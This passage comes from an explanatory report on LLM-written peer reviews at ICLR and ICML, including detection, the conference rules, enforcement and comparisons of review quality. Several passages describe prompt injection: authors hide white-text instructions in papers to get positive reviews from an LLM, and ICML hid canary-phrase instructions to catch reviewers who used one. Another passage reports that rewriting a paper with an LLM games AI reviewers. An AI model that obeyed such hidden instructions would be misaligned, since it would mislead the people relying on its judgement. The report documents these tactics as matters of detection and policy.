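The estimate for borderline papers seems large, since an extra 0.14 points on one review raises the average of four reviews by only 0.035. The score gap may be wider among the matched papers, or the wording of AI-assisted reviews may persuade area chairs, but chance or remaining differences between the papers could also have inflated the estimate. The matching also doesn't account for differences between reviewers, so if a lenient reviewer happened to use ChatGPT, that leniency would look like an effect of ChatGPT. Russo Latona and colleagues say that they cannot tell reviewers who polished their own text from those who copied an LLM's review.

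Some evidence from 2026 suggests that AI reviews contain less independent judgement. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* compares how well human and AI reviews predicted the conference's decisions on 1,850 papers that had at least two human and two AI reviews each. The average human score ranks a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one about 80% of the time, and the average AI score does so about 75% of the time. One would expect this gap if some reviewers had delegated their judgement to an LLM that was worse at it, but also if weaker reviewers used AI more, or if area chairs gave less weight to reviews that looked AI-written.

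AI reviews do not always favour authors, either. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* mentions earlier analyses in which AI reviews were harsher than human ones, and describes a paper withdrawn after two very negative reviews that Pangram classed as fully AI-generated. Some reviewers surely let an LLM judge the paper for them, as the reviews that include an LLM's introductory remarks suggest, but a difference in average scores cannot show how many did.

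### Why 10.6% and 21% do not give a growth rate

It is tempting to conclude that AI use doubled between ICLR 2024 and ICLR 2026, from 10.6% to 21%. But the figures measure different things:

| Estimate | Conference | Result | What it counts | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | ICLR 2024 | 10.6% | Sentences that an LLM wrote or substantially changed | Word frequencies |
| Russo Latona and colleagues | ICLR 2024 | At least 15.8% | Reviews with AI assistance | GPTZero |
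| Emi | ICLR 2026 | 21% | Reviews in the highest category of AI involvement | EditLens |

If every reviewer had an LLM write one sentence in five, the share of AI text would be 20%, but the share of fully AI-generated reviews might be zero. Dividing one share by the other therefore doesn't measure growth.

The 15.8% for 2024 and the 21% for 2026 are both shares of reviews, but they also aren't comparable, because only the 2024 figure includes reviews written with partial AI assistance. The closest match to the 15.8% is Pangram's finding that over half of the 2026 reviews had some AI involvement, but it comes from a different detector with different cut-offs.

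AI use almost certainly grew between 2024 and 2026. If Pangram's labels are roughly right, fully AI-generated reviews made up more than 21% of the review text in 2026, since they were longer than average. Liang and colleagues' method would count nearly all of that text as AI text, including reviews expanded from notes. The comparable share in 2024 was 10% to 14%. Measuring the growth rate would require running the same detector, with the same cut-offs, on the reviews from both years.

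### ICLR 2027

No one has yet systematically counted the AI-written reviews at ICLR 2027, and there are only reports from individual authors in November 2026. These reports can reveal particular bad reviews, but they are a poor guide to how common AI use is, because authors notice and publicise only some cases and have more reason to complain about a harsh review than a generous one.

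## ICLR's rules on AI use in reviewing and their enforcement

In August 2025, ICLR's program chairs introduced two rules on LLM use, which they explained on the ICLR blog. Anyone who uses an LLM on a paper or a review must disclose it, and authors and reviewers are responsible for everything they submit, including text from an LLM. These rules already applied when reviewers wrote the 2026 reviews that Pangram later analysed. The chairs presented the rules as new but based them on ICLR's Code of Ethics, which prohibits false claims and breaches of confidentiality. Reviewers in 2024 and 2025 presumably had to follow the Code too, but the explicit duty to disclose LLM use in a review appears to date from the 2026 conference.

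### Three cases under the 2026 rules

Reviewers could use ChatGPT to correct a review's grammar if they disclosed it. Failing to disclose it broke the first rule, even if every criticism was the reviewer's own.

The chairs did not ban reviewers from generating a whole review, but said this could violate the Code in two ways. The review might contain false statements about the paper, for which the reviewer would be responsible. The reviewer might also breach confidentiality by giving an unpublished paper to an LLM service, and the chairs could desk-reject all of the reviewer's own submissions for this. The confidentiality argument is weaker at ICLR because submissions are public during review. A reviewer who pasted in a paper, posted an accurate AI review and disclosed it might therefore have broken no rule, even though they never judged the paper themselves.

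In the third case, authors hide instructions in a paper, for example in white text on a white background, telling an LLM to write a positive review. The chairs treat this as attempted collusion. If it works, they hold both the authors and the reviewer accountable under the second rule, even if the reviewer never noticed the hidden text.

### What the chairs threatened and what they did

On 19 November 2025, as complaints about AI-written reviews spread, the chairs announced on the ICLR blog how they would enforce these rules. Reviewers who had posted very poor reviews, with false claims or hallucinated references, would face consequences, including desk rejection of their own papers. Detectors would help find suspicious reviews, but area chairs and senior area chairs would decide which ones were bad. Authors could send them evidence in confidence. The chairs expected this process to take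 one or two weeks and promised a public update on the rejected papers and irresponsible reviewers.

The procedure they described in ICLR's March 2026 retrospective was milder. They ran two detectors on every review, told area chairs which reviews both detectors had marked as entirely LLM-generated, and asked them to consider this when flagging low-quality reviews. Reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly flagged would lose their place in the reviewer pool, as in earlier years.

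The chairs did not report how many reviews both detectors marked, how many reviewers they removed, or whether they rejected any paper because its author had written a careless review. Without figures, nobody outside can tell whether they carried out the threat, so the threat is less likely to deter reviewers in later years.

Because detectors make mistakes, the chairs did not punish reviewers on detection alone. They also did not want to penalise someone who had used an LLM to help with the writing but whose judgements were reasonable. Saha and colleagues' tests support this caution. Even a detector that almost never flags purely human writing labelled most reviews that an LLM had expanded from human notes as AI. Requiring two detectors to agree removes errors that only one of them makes, but two good detectors would probably both flag an expanded review.

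The chairs were stricter with authors. They used software to look for hallucinated references in submissions, and at least three people examined each flagged paper. The chairs rejected every paper with a confirmed case, subject to appeal. It is easier to show that a cited work does not exist than to show that a reviewer did no thinking. But hallucinated references in reviews were also punishable, and the chairs did not report running the same check on reviews.

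Other organisers have relied more on detectors. NeurIPS used Pangram to check submissions to its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a viewpoint. It decided to desk-reject 178 of the submissions (18.4%) and to request evidence of substantial human work on another 123.

A security failure also disrupted ICLR's review process. On 27 November 2025, eight days after the announcement, the organisers learned that a bug in OpenReview had exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. Someone had already circulated the details of more than 10,000 submissions, and outsiders were harassing reviewers and offering them bribes. ICLR froze the discussion, restored all reviews and scores to their pre-discussion state, and gave every paper a new area chair. Reviewers could no longer correct a poor review after reading the authors' reply. The new area chairs had to read the existing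 exchanges and judge where the discussion would have led.

The area chairs who lost their papers had been the ones looking for careless reviewers. The chairs do not blame the leak for the lack of reported penalties, but it probably took time and attention away from enforcement.

### The 2027 procedure

For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* still allows reviewers to use AI tools to help them write. Besides disclosing this, a reviewer who uses an LLM to generate or edit any part of a review must fill in an additional box with their own original assessment of the paper, written without AI, and their exchanges with the LLM. If they polished the review over several rounds, they must include what they typed each time. Authors do not see the original assessment, but senior area chairs and program chairs may use it to check the review. The same rules apply to area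 chairs' meta-reviews, which sum up the reviews of a paper.

The chairs can then compare the original assessment with the final review. They treat a substantial mismatch, or any use of AI to write the original assessment, as misrepresentation. They may also use detectors. Penalties include desk rejection of all the reviewer's papers and restrictions on submitting to future conferences. The chairs suggest that reviewers consider skipping the LLM and posting their original text, because the chairs and authors are more interested in that.

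If one reviewer uses AI to polish ten blunt remarks and another has it write an equally polished review from the paper alone, a detector would probably give both reviews the same label. This procedure lets the first reviewer show the difference by producing the original remarks.

The procedure depends on honest reporting. If a reviewer does not disclose LLM use, the chairs have only a detector's result as evidence, as in 2026. A more careful cheater could generate the review first and then have an LLM write rough notes to match it. Short, informal notes are probably harder for a detector to classify than a full review.

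An honest reviewer takes a risk by disclosing AI use. If they learn from an LLM that they misread a theorem and correct the review, the final version may no longer match their original assessment. Their exchanges with the LLM would explain the change, but ICLR does not define a "substantial" mismatch. The rule therefore gives reviewers some reason to hide even reasonable uses of AI.

Checking would also take a lot of work. Pangram found some AI involvement in over half of the roughly 76,000 reviews in 2026. If a similar share of reviewers disclosed AI use in 2027, the chairs would have tens of thousands of assessments to compare. They would probably check mainly the reviews that a detector flags or that authors complain about, and authors cannot see the original assessment. Still, a reviewer who wants to delegate the whole review to AI must now also invent evidence, which would be hard to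 excuse as a misunderstanding of the rules.

### Submission caps and the record intake

The 2027 chairs also tried to limit how many papers needed reviewing. Each author could appear on at most 20 submissions, and on only one that had no qualified reviewer among its authors. A qualified reviewer was someone who had published at a major machine learning venue. Under ICLR's author guidelines, the organisers would randomly desk-reject papers that exceeded either limit.

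The 20-paper limit was unlikely to reduce the total by much, since fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded it in 2026. The other limit affected a larger group. According to the chairs' post on the ICLR blog, they desk-rejected a quarter of the 2026 submissions that had no qualified reviewer, and accepted the fully reviewed papers in this group at about half the rate of papers with an author on the program committee. They acknowledged that the new limit might tempt qualified researchers to lend their names to papers they had not worked on. They also promised a post about reviewers who delegate their responsibilities to AI, but had apparently not published it by early December 2026.

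Submissions reached a record despite the caps, at about 56,000 papers in the table Hiemstra posted. Times Higher Education's *Anger at 'arbitrary' conference rejections after submissions soar* (2026) reported that the organisers had cut the number of papers and that scholars considered the process unfair. The organisers replied that some culling was necessary after an "influx of poorly written AI-generated" work, which suggests that they rejected papers for apparent low quality as well as for exceeding the caps.

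In November, *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) counted 36,464 active submissions with three reviews, about two-thirds of the unofficial total. The rest may include papers that the organisers rejected, papers that authors withdrew, and papers with a different number of reviews. ICLR had planned to release the reviews on 29 October, but they became public on about 7 November, according to the dates in *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026).

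### What ICML's ban changed

ICML 2026 provides better evidence on whether rules change reviewers' behaviour, because its organisers enforced a ban on LLM use and ran a randomized trial. Reviewers not covered by the ban could use LLMs to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge papers or draft reviews.

To catch reviewers who broke the ban, the organisers hid instructions in each paper telling any LLM that read it to include two particular phrases in the review, according to Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. Some authors use the same trick to get favourable reviews. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by accident, and a person checked every flagged review. The organisers estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 1 in 10,000.

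The organisers caught 506 reviewers, who had written 795 of the offending reviews. Of these reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, and the organisers desk-rejected the 497 papers that depended on them. Because the reviewers had agreed not to use an LLM, the organisers did not have to show that the reviews were bad. ICLR 2026 allowed LLM use, so the same trap would have proved a violation there only if a reviewer had failed to disclose that use.

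The trap mainly catches reviewers who upload the paper and copy the answer with few changes, and it was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. It flagged about 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban, far below the 22.5% who admitted in the later survey to breaking the ban, even though the survey excluded reviewers who had already been caught. Reviewers who acknowledged inappropriate or borderline use often blamed their workload or said they were unsure of the limits.

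Even so, the ban reduced AI use. Dudík reports a comparison of 1,000 reviews by people randomly assigned to one policy or the other. Pangram classed 48.2% of the reviews under the ban as human-written, against 35.4% under the permissive policy. About half of the reviews under the ban still appeared to contain AI text. The organisers announced the desk rejections in March 2026, after reviewers had written these reviews, so it is unclear whether the rejections deterred anyone.

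The assigned policy had almost no effect on papers' acceptance rates or scores. Among papers whose authors allowed either policy, ICML accepted 27.0% of those randomly moved to the ban and 26.5% of the rest. Their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive policy, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. Adjusting for length removed about half of the difference in ratings, and a separate comparison of reviews of the same papers found no difference in quality.

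These results do not show that reviews written entirely by AI are harmless, since both policies forbade them. The ban also reduced AI use only modestly. According to Pangram, it raised the share of human-written reviews by 13 percentage points in the comparison of reviewers and by about 22 points in the comparison of papers. With so small a difference in AI use, the trial could not have detected an effect as small as the score gap that Russo Latona and colleagues found at ICLR 2024.

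### Should AI write reviews?

Restricting AI reviews would be harder to justify if they were better than human ones. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared 134 expert reviews of 124 academic drafts with reviews by Claude Opus 4.8. The experts came from a service that pays its reviewers and whose reviews authors rate highly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged the reviews, and former journal editors judged a sample without knowing which were AI-written. The AI reviews scored better on every measure and contained incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews. King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether the AI judge preferred AI prose.

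This is good evidence that AI can give authors useful feedback, but less direct evidence about conference reviewing. The service told its reviewers to help authors improve their drafts and not to focus on whether a paper met a standard, while ICLR reviewers must also help the conference choose between papers. King and Worthington cite two comparisons at medical journals with opposite results. Human reviewers raised more detailed points than ChatGPT on 119 articles at one journal, while two editors at another preferred AI reviews of 40 manuscripts on most criteria.

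Critics have questioned whether AI scores are stable enough for choosing papers. Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had several models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each. Voss (2026) reports in *56.5% Score Drift* that even the most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for only 56.5% of the papers, and considers this a basic failure. But ten identical scores is a demanding test, because a model that gave its usual score 94.5% of the time would pass it for only about 57% of papers. The scores stayed within one point of each other for at least 91.5% of papers.

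Human reviewers also disagree with one another. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* found a correlation of only 0.20 between one ICLR 2027 reviewer's score and those of the other two, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Newer models matched human scores at least as well as other reviewers did. Variation between repeated AI reviews is therefore a weak reason to prefer human ones.

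The choice of model may matter more. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) compared six AI reviewers on the same 150 papers. Three of them rated at least 96% of the papers a weak accept or better, so their ratings would be little help in choosing papers for a conference that accepts about 27%. Authors can also game AI scores. The ICML 2026 position paper *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* found that having an LLM rewrite a paper could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers. It also found that AI reviews agree with one another too much, so several of them offer fewer perspectives than several human reviews.

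A December 2026 study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues suggests that AI reviews cannot simply replace human ones. They tested eight models from different developers on 1,404 machine learning submissions. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), the eight reviews combined missed between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified. This measure does not count problems that only the AI noticed, so it does not show that the AI reviews were worse overall.

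Another objection to reviews written entirely by AI applies even if they are good. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, an AI review cost about six cents on average, so conferences and authors can easily get their own. A reviewer who submits one under their own name adds little that the area chair could not have obtained without them, and takes one of about four reviewer places on a paper that could have gone to someone offering human judgement, which is in short supply.

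If AI reviews are worth having, a conference can generate them itself and label them. AAAI, a general AI conference, did this in 2026, adding one AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. In the ICML survey, 53.9% of respondents supported some pilot of this kind and 29.9% opposed it. King and Worthington's results support labelled AI reviews more than they support letting reviewers pass off an LLM's judgement as their own.

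Reviewers may also gradually let LLMs replace their own judgement. Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that early-career researchers do much of the reviewing, usually unpaid, and that those who are overburdened are tempted to automate it. One ICML respondent admitted that an LLM had sometimes influenced their final judgement. *Twice-Told Critiques* found that criticisms of the same paper overlapped more at ICLR 2027 than in 2026. More reviewers taking their points from LLMs could explain the increase, but other causes are possible, since a new review form raised the overlap in 2023.

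The crowding-out argument assumes that the reviewer would otherwise have read the paper properly. An overworked reviewer might have written only three vague lines, and the authors might have learned more from an AI review. Some ICML respondents also objected that unenforceable restrictions "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors".

For 2027, reviewers and area chairs cannot see the official AI feedback that authors received from Google's Paper Assistant Tool, and ICLR does not use it in the review process. The 2027 chairs distinguish a paper's correctness, which is mostly objective but can take enormous work to verify, from its significance, which they regard as a matter of a research community's taste. AI could take over much of the checking, but the chairs say researchers will never give up deciding which results matter.
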